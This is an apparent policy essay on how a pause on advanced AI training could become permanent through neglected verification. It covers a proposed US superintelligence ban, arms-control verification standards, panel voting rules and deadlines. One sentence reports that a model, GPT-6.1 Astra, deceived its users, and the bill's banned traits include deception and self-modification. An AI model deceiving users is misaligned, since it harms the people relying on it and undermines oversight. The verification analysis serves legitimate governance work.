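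Some other states have repealed similar bans, including Wisconsin in 2016 and West Virginia in 2022. Both wanted the option of nuclear power, so they removed the condition without waiting for a federal repository. An AI halt could easily end the same way, with the verification work unfinished.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The nearest American counterpart for AI is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence could regulate it. The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is ten times the upper limit in the draft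 treaty by Scher and colleagues. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The pause ends when a regulatory department is ready, which is a broader condition than completing verification. But the department would check what developers do, so the same people have the same reasons to hurry or delay its preparation.

How long the pause lasts depends a good deal on what counts as ready. Stan describes the bill as requiring the department to be fully staffed and to have set clear rules. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary released before the bill, ask that the regulator be "up and running", with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A department could be up and running with 50 people, but few large government departments ever fill every post, so a strict reading of "fully staffed" could make the pause permanent. A lax reading could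 end it as soon as the department had filled a short list of posts that it had drawn up itself.

Congress would control the department's funding, and the sponsors' summary doesn't include a budget. A law can create a department without giving it enough money to operate, and spending bills normally need the president's signature. If Congress funded 200 staff when the work needed 2,000, the department would have trouble reviewing models, and the pause could last longer without anyone having voted to extend it.

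The president would nominate the department's head, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee. Lau and colleagues put the new Senate at 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, so a nominee backed by every Republican would still need six Democratic votes and the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. Democrats will also run the committees that hold the confirmation hearings. A president can decline to nominate anyone, and a hostile Senate can reject every nominee.

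Honest delay is most likely while the department is writing the rules. Federal agencies normally publish a draft, take comments, answer them and issue a final version, and the White House reviews important drafts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to almost fourteen. Developers could then challenge the final rules in court. If judges struck them down, somebody would have to decide whether the pause was back in force.

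American law has a test like the WTO's. A court can compel an agency to take action it has "unreasonably delayed". But judges are reluctant to set an agency's priorities, and they can't order the Senate to confirm a nominee or Congress to provide money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed the 2013 court order on Yucca Mountain until its money ran out.

### A president who dislikes the law

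President Trump would be unlikely to sign this bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that, the week the bill was introduced, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever won superintelligence would win. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

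The election improved those odds, but not by enough. The bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats have at least 259 representatives and 56 senators, and many of them may not want a pause. The bill would probably become law only after a disaster or under a different president.

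Suppose Trump reluctantly signs the bill after a disaster. He would be responsible for building the department that could end a pause he dislikes. Refusing to build it would only prolong the pause, so his best course would be to build it quickly and badly. He could nominate someone who shared his views, declare a small staff sufficient and approve a few pages of undemanding rules. The sponsors' summary says the rules must "ensure" safe development, and a court could enforce that requirement. But someone with the right to sue would have to get the case to a judge before developers finished training.

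Senators who wanted a long pause would have the opposite incentive. They could reasonably reject weak nominees, then go on rejecting better ones. The most lasting stalemate wouldn't require a conspiracy. The president would nominate candidates the Senate couldn't accept, the Senate would wait for the next president, and the pause would continue while they argued about personnel.

Even a completed department might let little AI development resume. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Some models already deceive their users, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did. Casar said the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce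 Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' press release. If regulators read these bans broadly, the department could open on time and approve almost nothing, which would keep the pause going in practice after it had legally ended.

Sanders had proposed a more open-ended condition in March 2026. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Congress had passed no such law in the preceding years, though nothing prevented it. The moratorium might push Congress to act, since builders and local governments would lose money until it did. But anyone who wanted no more data centres would only have to prevent a majority from agreeing on such a law.

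### An empty chair at the consumer bureau

The United States has already made some of a new regulator's powers depend on an appointment. After the financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010 to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending. The bureau opened a year later without a director. It could enforce existing consumer laws against large banks, a power it had inherited from other regulators. But the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had concluded that it could not use some of its new powers until it had a confirmed director. The most important of these was supervision of nonbank lenders, such as payday lenders and many mortgage companies.

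In May 2011, before there was a nominee, 44 Republican senators said they would not confirm anyone from either party until Congress changed the bureau's structure. They wanted a board to replace the single director, and they wanted Congress to set the bureau's budget each year. President Obama nominated Richard Cordray that July. In December the Senate voted 53 to 45 to proceed, seven votes short of the 60 then needed.

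The senators made a serious argument about how much power one official should have, and they stated their demands openly. They also gained from the vacancy for as long as the dispute lasted. Payday lenders could benefit just by waiting, without having to prove that the law was bad or win a vote to repeal it.

Obama appointed Cordray without the Senate's approval on 4 January 2012, claiming that the Senate was in recess, and the bureau began its programme for supervising non-bank lenders the next day. The Senate confirmed him in July 2013, by 66 votes to 34, in a deal to avoid a change in its rules. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that other appointments Obama had made on the same day as Cordray's were invalid, because the Senate had not been in recess. A future president therefore has much less chance of filling a post this way.

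A vacancy at the head of the bureau left lenders freer, but one at the Department of Artificial Intelligence would leave developers unable to train. Companies that usually lobby against regulators would therefore want this one's head confirmed as soon as possible, and campaigners who had demanded a regulator might be content to see the post stay vacant. Since Cordray's nomination, the Senate has also lowered the threshold for bringing a nomination to a vote to a bare majority, so 41 senators can no longer hold one up for two years, but a majority still can.

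The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later showed that an agency can lose its staff after it has hired them. Congress had protected the bureau's budget by letting it draw money from the Federal Reserve instead of asking for an annual appropriation. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In April the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, and the dispute went to court. A Department of Artificial Intelligence could likewise be fully staffed on the day the pause ended and nearly empty a year later, with nobody checking whether developers followed the rules for training.

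### Would a permanent halt be a bad thing?

In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that a pause meant to be temporary could become indefinite, which would deny people the benefits of advanced AI for a very long time. He also thought that enforcing a long worldwide pause would probably require something close to a world government. As computers and algorithms improved, dangerous training would get easier, and authorities would have to watch more people more closely to prevent it.

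The rising burden of enforcement could also end the halt, because governments may give up on one that needs more and more surveillance. Barnett worries about what happens if they build the surveillance instead. How likely they are to do so depends on how frightened they are, and an AI disaster bad enough to start a worldwide halt could leave them very frightened.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive will die without a great medical advance, so he argues that they should often accept a substantial risk of catastrophe to get one. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more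 harm than good. A halt that began years too early and then continued by default would be a clear example.

Rough arithmetic shows how this view limits the length of a halt. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that safe superintelligence would immediately prevent all those deaths. Counting only people now alive, another year of halt is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk of killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's simulation, the third year of a mutual halt reduces the risk of catastrophe from 7 per cent to 2.3 per cent. If the risk kept falling by two-thirds a year, the fourth year would remove about 1.5 points and the fifth only about 0.5, so the halt should end after four years.

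How long a halt is justified depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, the justified halt would be about two years longer. Counting future generations would justify a much longer one, because extinction would prevent them from living. But the calculation assumes that safety research continues at a useful pace. A neglected halt loses people and money, so its fifth year might barely reduce the risk. Someone who would accept ten years of well-funded work could reasonably object to a three-year halt in which nobody did any.

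The AI Futures Project's planners worry less about permanence because they expect a permanent pause to break down, as the START agreements did. But an October 2026 paper proposing a "hardwired pause" argues that a halt could last a decade. Gan's baseline lasts less than two years, because the response window shrinks as both sides add chips. A decade would probably require far cheaper monitoring, or chips that are much harder to use for forbidden training.

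Others would be pleased if some of these restrictions never ended. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. These conditions might never be met, and many of the statement's supporters would accept that. Sanders and Casar go further by proposing a ban on superintelligence with no condition for lifting it. But Casar has also said he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs from AI, and the bill would let companies train other advanced systems once the department had its rules in place.

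A policy can consistently ban superintelligence permanently and pause other AI development near the frontier temporarily. But if neglect makes the pause permanent too, it goes beyond what voters accepted, since agreeing never to build a superintelligence doesn't mean agreeing to do without a somewhat better medical model in 2040. A campaigner who thinks any such model brings superintelligence closer will see little difference between the ban and a permanent pause, and so has little reason to help finish setting up the regulator.

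### What makes a halt last

A halt written into domestic law is more likely to last through neglect than one agreed between rival states. Once a pause is law, ending it early takes new legislation, and the obstacles that made the bill hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. Under present Senate rules, 41 senators can usually block a repeal, and a president who supports the pause can veto one. California's ban has survived for similar reasons. If the law has no expiry date, the halt continues unless the legislature acts to end it.

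A halt is more likely to become permanent if the people who could finish the work do not suffer from the delay, as with the federal officials responsible for nuclear waste, and if the companies under the halt have something else to sell. Developers earning well from existing models may learn to live with a halt, while those most desperate to resume may go bankrupt and stop lobbying. A halt that harms everybody a little each month can last a long time, particularly if the people harmed most are patients who will never know which treatment they missed.

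A halt is less likely to become permanent if a rival outside it keeps training. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. If China kept training, each new Chinese model would give opponents of the pause another argument for repeal. California never faced comparable pressure over its moratorium on new nuclear plants, because a reactor in Arizona does not threaten Los Angeles and can even supply it with electricity.

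If both states have stopped, neglecting verification can still end the halt. Each agreed only because it expects the other to comply, and late or poor verification undermines that expectation. Either can leave without approval from any other country's legislature, and unlike the whaling moratorium, a halt between two leading states would not survive one of them leaving.

A halt can also fail gradually while the law stays in force, because the law restricts less and less. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result each year, then after five years a training run just below 10²⁵ operations would achieve what would have taken 32 times as many when the pause began. Developers would then have less reason to fight for repeal, and politicians less reason to revisit the law. Lowering the limit each year would preserve its effect, but that would take technical work, and a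 neglected regulator is unlikely to have the staff for it.

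## Who should decide that verification is ready, and by what standard?

If an agreement specifies neither who declares verification ready nor what they must establish first, verification is easier to rush, delay or neglect. Drafters can't leave the question to experts' judgment, because informed people acting in good faith already disagree about what inspectors could do today.

### Two honest answers

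Choussat and Khoja are confident in whole-lab inspection because AI companies already monitor themselves closely. They write that most companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, so inspectors would mainly need read-only access to existing systems. Inspectors could start with the jobs using the most computing power, question the people who submitted them, and have AI agents search the remaining records for signs of a violation. Choussat and Khoja compare hiding an unapproved training run from such inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing.

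Clymer sets a much stricter standard in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an undated forum post. Clymer asks whether governments could quickly equip data centres to run existing models but not train new ones at anything like the usual speed. At least one of three measures would have to work. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs, estimate how much computation all the declared jobs needed, and show that this was more than 95 per cent of the chips' capacity. They could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes to keep undeclared models from staying there for long. Or they could rerun a sample of outputs to confirm that the declared model produced them, leaving less than 0.01 per cent of the outgoing data unexplained. Prototypes at the time left about 1 per cent unexplained, and Clymer knew of none that met any of the three thresholds.

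The two answers barely contradict each other because they address different questions. Choussat and Khoja ask whether people in a known company could hide forbidden work from inspectors who can see nearly everything. Clymer asks what equipment could guarantee if nobody trusted the people or the existing hardware. In a reply to a comment, Clymer accepted that looking over people's shoulders at internal documents was also a valid check, but had left it out as unsuited to international agreements. Choussat and Khoja leave the detection of hidden projects to chip makers' records, satellite images and electricity use. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

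Clymer's 95 per cent is the share of computation that inspectors can explain, not the chance that they catch a cheat. Suppose a country declares a million chips and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of their work. The unexplained work is equivalent to the output of 50,000 chips. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and a developer could somehow use them together efficiently, they would reach 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 11 hours. Clymer chose the figure because a state might hide around 5 per cent of its chips elsewhere anyway, so secretly using a smaller share of the declared ones would add little. The figure is a sensible test of whether training would slow down a lot, but meeting it would not rule out a breach of the treaty.

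A minister in a hurry to resume could accurately quote Choussat and Khoja as saying that inspectors can already enforce detailed rules. But they also expect states to use the time that inspections buy to develop more thorough methods. A minister who wanted to wait could accurately quote Clymer as saying that nobody had built the necessary tools, although Clymer spent only about a week on the question and later added a note saying that developing the measures on short notice was feasible.

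Consulting more widely might not settle the matter, because experts disagree so much that a politician can find a qualified one to support almost any restart date. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports experts' estimates of what it would take to build verification into AI hardware in a form that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic was two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it could not be done.

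### What "adequate" meant in arms control

Nuclear negotiators had a similar argument. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, and the US Senate had to consider whether compliance could be verified. In *SALT II*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University, Milburn and Watman (1979) called verification adequate if it "makes the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation", even if it didn't catch every violation. They thought the evidence only had to make the other side uneasy enough to ask questions, not convince a court.

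Milburn and Watman supported this with a calculation. A new Soviet weapon would have to go through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, the chance that all four would go unnoticed was 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. A secret AI project also has several stages that someone might notice, such as buying chips, connecting power and recruiting engineers. But the calculation assumes that the stages are independent. A state that hides the whole project inside one military base may conceal every stage with the same precautions, and then the chance that the project goes unnoticed is closer to 50 per cent. Milburn and Watman could also assume that a weapons programme would take at least ten years, whereas a training run may take a few months.

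SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reached a similar conclusion in its 1985 book *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*. The book argued that the only workable standard was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, and that a standard treating every violation as equally serious would break down under the political tension it created. Critics thought SIPRI's standard was far too relaxed. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that verification had not deterred Soviet violations and that many of them, including a new missile, the SS-25, were militarily significant. If so, verification had failed even by SIPRI's standard.

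Part of the problem was that nobody had defined "adequate" verification numerically. By SIPRI's account, three American administrations gave the SALT agreements excellent compliance reports, and President Reagan's then rejected them on the same evidence. His officials preferred the term "effective" verification, which SIPRI linked to a belief that even a small military advantage mattered. The book concluded that arguments about verification are often really about whether arms control is a good idea. AI will surely have the same problem, because someone who thinks any restart is reckless can always judge the inspectors inadequate.

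Stating the standard as a number would at least make such a change to it visible. The standard also needs a time limit. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes definitions of two relevant periods from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn its nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Detection time is how long inspectors may take to notice that material is missing, and it should be short enough to leave time to act.

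Negotiators of an AI agreement could require, for example, that inspectors have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting an unauthorised training run above 10²⁵ operations within two months of its start. They might disagree about each number, but they would settle it before anyone knew the test results. The time limit has to fit within the response window, which in Gan's model shrinks from twelve months on the first day of a halt to 5.74 months after two years. If inspectors make findings at a steady rate of m per month, a 90 per cent chance of detection within w months requires m = 2.3/w. The required rate therefore rises from 0.19 to 0.40 findings a month over those two years, so a standard with a fixed time limit would slowly become too lax.

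Detecting most violations is also much harder than deterring them. In Gan's model, about a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat is enough to deter cheating, so it would be adequate by Milburn and Watman's definition. A 90 per cent chance takes six times as many findings and costs six times as much, which is far more than the states in the model would pay. Negotiators who want the higher figure need cheaper monitoring, while those who accept the lower one are assuming that their rival calculates the odds as they do.

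Finally, the standard has to suit the rules for resumed training, which are harder to check than a halt. Nuclear weapons raised the same difficulty. SIPRI judged that existing methods could easily verify a complete freeze on producing, testing and deploying nuclear weapons, but that a freeze that allowed states to replace and modernise them was as hard to verify as any other limit.

### Who could certify readiness

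Developers know their own systems best, but no developer should have the deciding vote on when it may resume. OpenAI's decisions about restarting its own training show both that this knowledge is valuable and that outsiders can do little with a company's confidence. Developers can still supply evidence. One of Scher's 28 mechanisms has five or more employees from different divisions of a company sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. This is easy to do, but Scher thinks it would be useless against a highly competent adversary. A similar statement that inspectors had received all the access they asked for might be worth having.

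The two leading governments will have to agree that verification is ready in any case, because either could withdraw from the halt. They will also have evidence that nobody else sees. SIPRI observed that the superpowers were as reluctant to share their monopoly on monitoring technology as to give up their dominance in nuclear weapons, and the United States and China would presumably be as reluctant to share their intelligence. A joint commission of experts could settle many ambiguous findings before they became public accusations. SIPRI considered this perhaps the most important form of cooperation. However, a new president could reject the commission's conclusions, as Reagan rejected those on SALT. If both governments wanted to resume AI development, they could also agree to overlook a weakness in verification, putting everyone else at risk.

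An international agency would give other countries a say in the decision and could keep its staff through changes of government. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to take charge of atomic energy. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, the first dispute with the Soviet Union was over how the controls related to the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, rather than how much inspection was needed. Baruch's plan would have given the authority time to become effective and introduced its controls in stages. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, and the plan failed.

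Even an agency with strong legal powers depends on its members. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) notes that an on-site inspection gives only a snapshot of one place at one time, and that the host state has to agree to every part of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention tried to remove the need for consent by letting any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal. According to Scher, no state has ever used that power. An AI agency could likewise have every right it needed to test the system but never conduct a crucial inspection because no member requested it.

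An independent panel seems the obvious choice to decide that verification is ready, but it would be hard to assemble. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes the difficulty of identifying a third party whom everyone trusts to carry out audits. Most people in this small field have a view or an interest. Scher helped to draft a treaty for a long halt. Choussat and Khoja work for the Center for AI Safety and argue for a slowdown. Others build the equipment that a panel would be judging. None of this should disqualify anyone, since nearly everyone with the relevant knowledge has an interest, but the two sides would have to choose the members jointly and publish the members' connections.

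It would probably be best for an independent panel to decide whether the test results met the agreed standard, and for the two governments to decide whether to restart. NASA did something like this before the 2005 Shuttle launch, and it launched despite the panel's findings. An AI agreement could forbid a restart without a favourable finding. The governments could still amend or ignore the agreement, but they would have to do so openly rather than by calling an unfinished verification system ready.

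### How many votes

Suppose five panel members vote independently. Each has a 20 per cent chance of approving an inadequate system and the same chance of refusing an adequate one. The number of votes needed for approval then determines which mistake the panel is more likely to make.

| Votes needed | Chance of approving an inadequate system | Chance of refusing an adequate system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
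| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring unanimity almost rules out premature approval, but the panel then refuses two adequate systems in three. If one member refuses whatever the evidence, a panel that needs unanimity never approves anything. A panel that needs four votes then refuses an adequate system 59 per cent of the time, and one that needs three, a simple majority, does so 18 per cent of the time. A member who approves everything does most harm under a simple majority, where the chance of approving an inadequate system rises to 18 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent when four votes are needed.

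Requiring four votes out of five looks like a reasonable compromise for a technical panel. A wrong refusal causes a delay of some months, and the builders can try again, whereas a wrong approval may let someone train a dangerous model that nobody can recall. But the builders of a bad system can also reapply, and ten attempts with independent votes would raise its chance of approval from 0.7 to 6.5 per cent. The panel should therefore hear a second application only if something relevant has changed. Real members would also make some of the same mistakes, because they would read the same test reports and have similar training, so a high threshold protects against premature approval less well than the table suggests.

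When governments vote on whether verification is ready, the voting threshold matters less than which states can leave the agreement. Requiring a qualified majority stops one small state from blocking a restart, but a large enough minority still can, as whaling governments found when they needed three-quarters of the votes. The rule also allows a coalition to outvote the United States or China. A leading state will stop trusting the agreement if the coalition votes to resume over its objection, and may leave if it has lost patience and the coalition votes to wait.

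That makes it hard to avoid requiring the consent of both leading powers. This rule favours delay when they disagree, since either can refuse alone, but it gives no protection against haste when both want to resume, however many other countries object. A technical panel with members from those other countries would be most useful then.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence on what makes inspectors tell the truth, though it comes from factories. In Gujarat, India, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the plant traditionally chose and paid. The rules included safeguards, such as a limit of three consecutive years with the same audit firm and loss of certification for false reports, but regulators, auditors and plants all privately agreed that the reports were unreliable.

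Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 2009 and 2010, about half the plants, chosen at random, had auditors under new terms:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
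- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

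Under the old terms, plants that reported a payment had paid auditors an average of about 24,000 rupees, less than a real set of measurements usually cost. Some auditors presumably took none. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for fine-particle air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the reported readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

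The new terms reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements in the same year and reported more pollution at the plants where the new terms applied, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new terms also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

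The experiment could not show which of the changes caused the improvement, because the same plants received them all together. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges that repeated the readings might have begun colluding with the auditors.

### What AI inspectors could copy

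The payment arrangement is the easiest part to copy. If developers and governments paid a fixed share into a common fund before the work began, a company could not reward a lenient assessor with another contract, and a government could not cut off funding to a strict one. The fund would have to pay enough for real testing, or the panel might write reports without taking measurements, as Gujarat's auditors apparently did. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the verification tests, without the first team knowing which ones.

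The repeat measurements worked because a factory's pollution was still there to measure ten days later. Nobody can remeasure a secret training run that every inspector missed. The nearest substitute is a trial in which a test team hides a run and therefore knows the right answer. Inspectors can be paid for accuracy in these trials, but not for accuracy about real secret runs, which a skilled government may hide better than any test team.

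Random assignment would also be less effective in an AI agreement than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms and a regulator that could tell a plant which one to accept. An AI agreement would have a few important developers and perhaps a few hundred qualified inspectors, and China would not accept an American inspector just because the choice was random. It might accept a random choice from a list after each side had struck out a few names.

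Gujarat's auditors also had a reason to err in only one direction. An AI inspector might err in either direction, to please a developer desperate to resume or a government that hopes the halt will last, so the bonus has to fall for false alarms as well as missed runs. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's power, but if no one will act on a report that the United States or China has failed a test, more honest inspectors may change very little.

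### Making both mistakes harder

Negotiators should fix the test before the builders start work, including the number of trials and of allowed misses. As with the voting rule, this means choosing between the two errors. Suppose the standard is a 90 per cent detection rate, and a system that only just reaches it must have no more than about a 5 per cent chance of passing. Several tests would meet this requirement, but a good system would be much more likely to pass some of them than others.

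| Hidden runs in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a system finding 90% passes | Chance that a system finding 97% passes | Duration at five trials a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 41% | 6 weeks |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 72% | 12 weeks |
| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 87% | 18 weeks |

The shortest test allows no mistakes, so it sounds the strictest, but a very good system would fail it more often than not. Testing for twelve more weeks would cut the risk of failing such a system by more than half. If negotiators wait until the system is built to choose a test, each side will know which one favors it.

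The trials are only as good as the attackers who hide the runs, so somebody should pay skilled ones to try to defeat the system. Amodo, an engineering firm building a pilot system for rerunning AI outputs, describes an early version of this arrangement in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 chips while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is the companies' own description, and both would benefit if governments bought such systems, but giving the attackers control of the plan is the right idea.

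In a real agreement, each side should supply some of the attackers, because American engineers will look hardest for ways China might cheat, and Chinese engineers for ways America might. They could work in what the UN board calls neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together so that neither had to expose its own machines. Paying a bounty for each flaw would encourage effort, but it could also encourage people who want delay to keep reporting trivial flaws. The bounty, and any power to stop the restart, should therefore apply only to flaws that would let a forbidden run go undetected for longer than the agreed detection time.

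Panel members who disagree with the majority should publish their reasons before the governments decide. The Shuttle panel's seven critics published theirs after the flight, too late to affect it. Some details must stay secret, because a description of a weakness is useful to a cheat. SIPRI also acknowledged that uncertainty about what inspectors can see helps deter violations, but it thought governments had kept far too much secret, leaving the public with little more than leaks and guesswork. The panel could publish the votes, the test scores and the general nature of each objection, and give the two governments the rest.

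Refusals need as much explanation as approvals. An official who approves a system normally signs something and may have to answer for it later, while one who wants delay can often just not sign. The agreement should require anyone who withholds approval to name the test the system failed, or the new evidence that makes the test inadequate, and to say what result would be good enough. The panel could count a refusal without such reasons as an abstention and reduce the number of votes needed to match. These rules couldn't force a reluctant government to restart, but its officials would have to put their objections in writing, where other people could check them.

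## Would a deadline help?

The whaling talks could stop in 2006 because no date obliged anyone to finish them. The drafters of an AI halt could try to prevent this by requiring verification to be ready within, say, three years, but they would also have to specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Either the halt lapses and training may resume, or the halt continues until the parties agree to end it. This default rule matters more than the date because it determines who gains by doing nothing.

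A deadline doesn't stop people from delaying verification, though it may change which side does it. If the halt lapses when the deadline passes with verification unfinished, those who want to resume training can dispute every test until the last day and then start. If the halt continues instead, delay helps those who want it to last.

The oil embargo on Iraq shows how much depends on the default. The embargo was to continue until the UN Security Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, so the United States alone could prolong it with a veto. If it had instead expired every two years unless the Council renewed it, Russia, France or China could have ended it by vetoing the renewal, on the same evidence about Iraq's weapons.

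### Choosing the default

Suppose that resuming too early costs nine times as much as waiting needlessly. Set the cost of a needless wait at 1 and the cost of a premature restart at 9, and let p be the chance that verification is ready when the deadline passes without a decision. Then

expected cost if the halt lapses = 9 × (1 − p)

expected cost if the halt continues = 1 × p.

A lapse is the better default only when p is above 90 per cent. At 80 per cent, a lapse has an expected loss of 1.8, and continuing has an expected loss of 0.8. The weight of nine on a premature restart is invented, and people will disagree about it. Someone who mainly worries about delayed medical treatments might choose two, which lowers the threshold to 67 per cent, while someone who thinks a premature restart could kill everyone might choose a thousand, which raises it to 99.9 per cent.

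The default rule also applies only when nobody has approved the system, which is some evidence that it is inadequate. With the error rates assumed earlier, a five-member panel that needs four votes approves an adequate system about 74 per cent of the time and an inadequate one less than 1 per cent of the time. If drafters start with a 90 per cent chance that verification will be ready, that chance falls to about 70 per cent once the deadline passes without an approval. The lower figure is the relevant one when they decide whether the halt should lapse by default.

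The choice of default also changes the chance that verification will be ready on time. Suppose that chance would be 92 per cent if everyone worked on it honestly. That is above the threshold, so the drafters choose a lapse. Developers now know that training will resume whether or not verification is ready, and they move their engineers to other projects. The chance of readiness falls to 75 per cent, and the expected loss from the lapse rises to 2.25. If the default had been to continue the halt, its supporters might have stalled, but the loss from a needless wait is never more than 1, so continuing would have been the better choice.

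Letting the halt lapse at a deadline could also raise the chance that verification gets finished. Campaigners who fear an unchecked restart would have a strong reason to get the checks done, and might stop raising small objections. Which effect is larger depends on who does the work. Developers and chip makers own most of the equipment that verification has to run on, so their loss of interest would probably lower the chance more than the campaigners' urgency would raise it.

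The calculation so far favours letting the halt continue, but it assumes that a needless wait does the same harm however long it lasts. If a six-month wait does 1 unit of harm, an 18-month wait does 3, and the threshold for a lapse drops to 75 per cent. A wait of four and a half years does 9, and the threshold drops to 50 per cent. California's wait has lasted half a century. A halt that continues by default needs another decision soon afterwards, because the case for that default weakens with each year of waiting.

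### How older treaties end

Finke points out that the people drafting limits on AI have paid little attention to how those limits should end, and looks for models in nine older treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them includes criteria for ending the treaty once its goal has been met. Each sets out how long it lasts, how a dissatisfied state can leave, or both.

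Several arms control treaties have had a fixed term. The START treaty on nuclear weapons ran for 15 years, with an optional five-year extension. Its successor, New START, ran for ten, and the United States and Russia used the one extension it allowed, though Russia suspended its participation before the end and the treaty has now expired. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a minimum term of about 14 years. Any party could end it then or later by giving two years' notice, and Japan did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years. When that ended in 1995, its members agreed without a vote to extend the treaty indefinitely, so a deadline can lead to a temporary arrangement becoming permanent as well as to its ending.

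Other treaties have no end date but let a state leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed this if extraordinary events had jeopardised a party's supreme interests. The United States used the clause to leave in 2002, citing the threat from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many governments still regard North Korea as a member in breach.

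It isn't surprising that none of these treaties ends when it succeeds. A world that has destroyed its biological weapons still needs a ban on making them, and the ozone layer would still need protection after it had recovered. An AI halt that is meant to end has a different purpose, so its drafters have few examples to copy, but that is a weak argument against trying.

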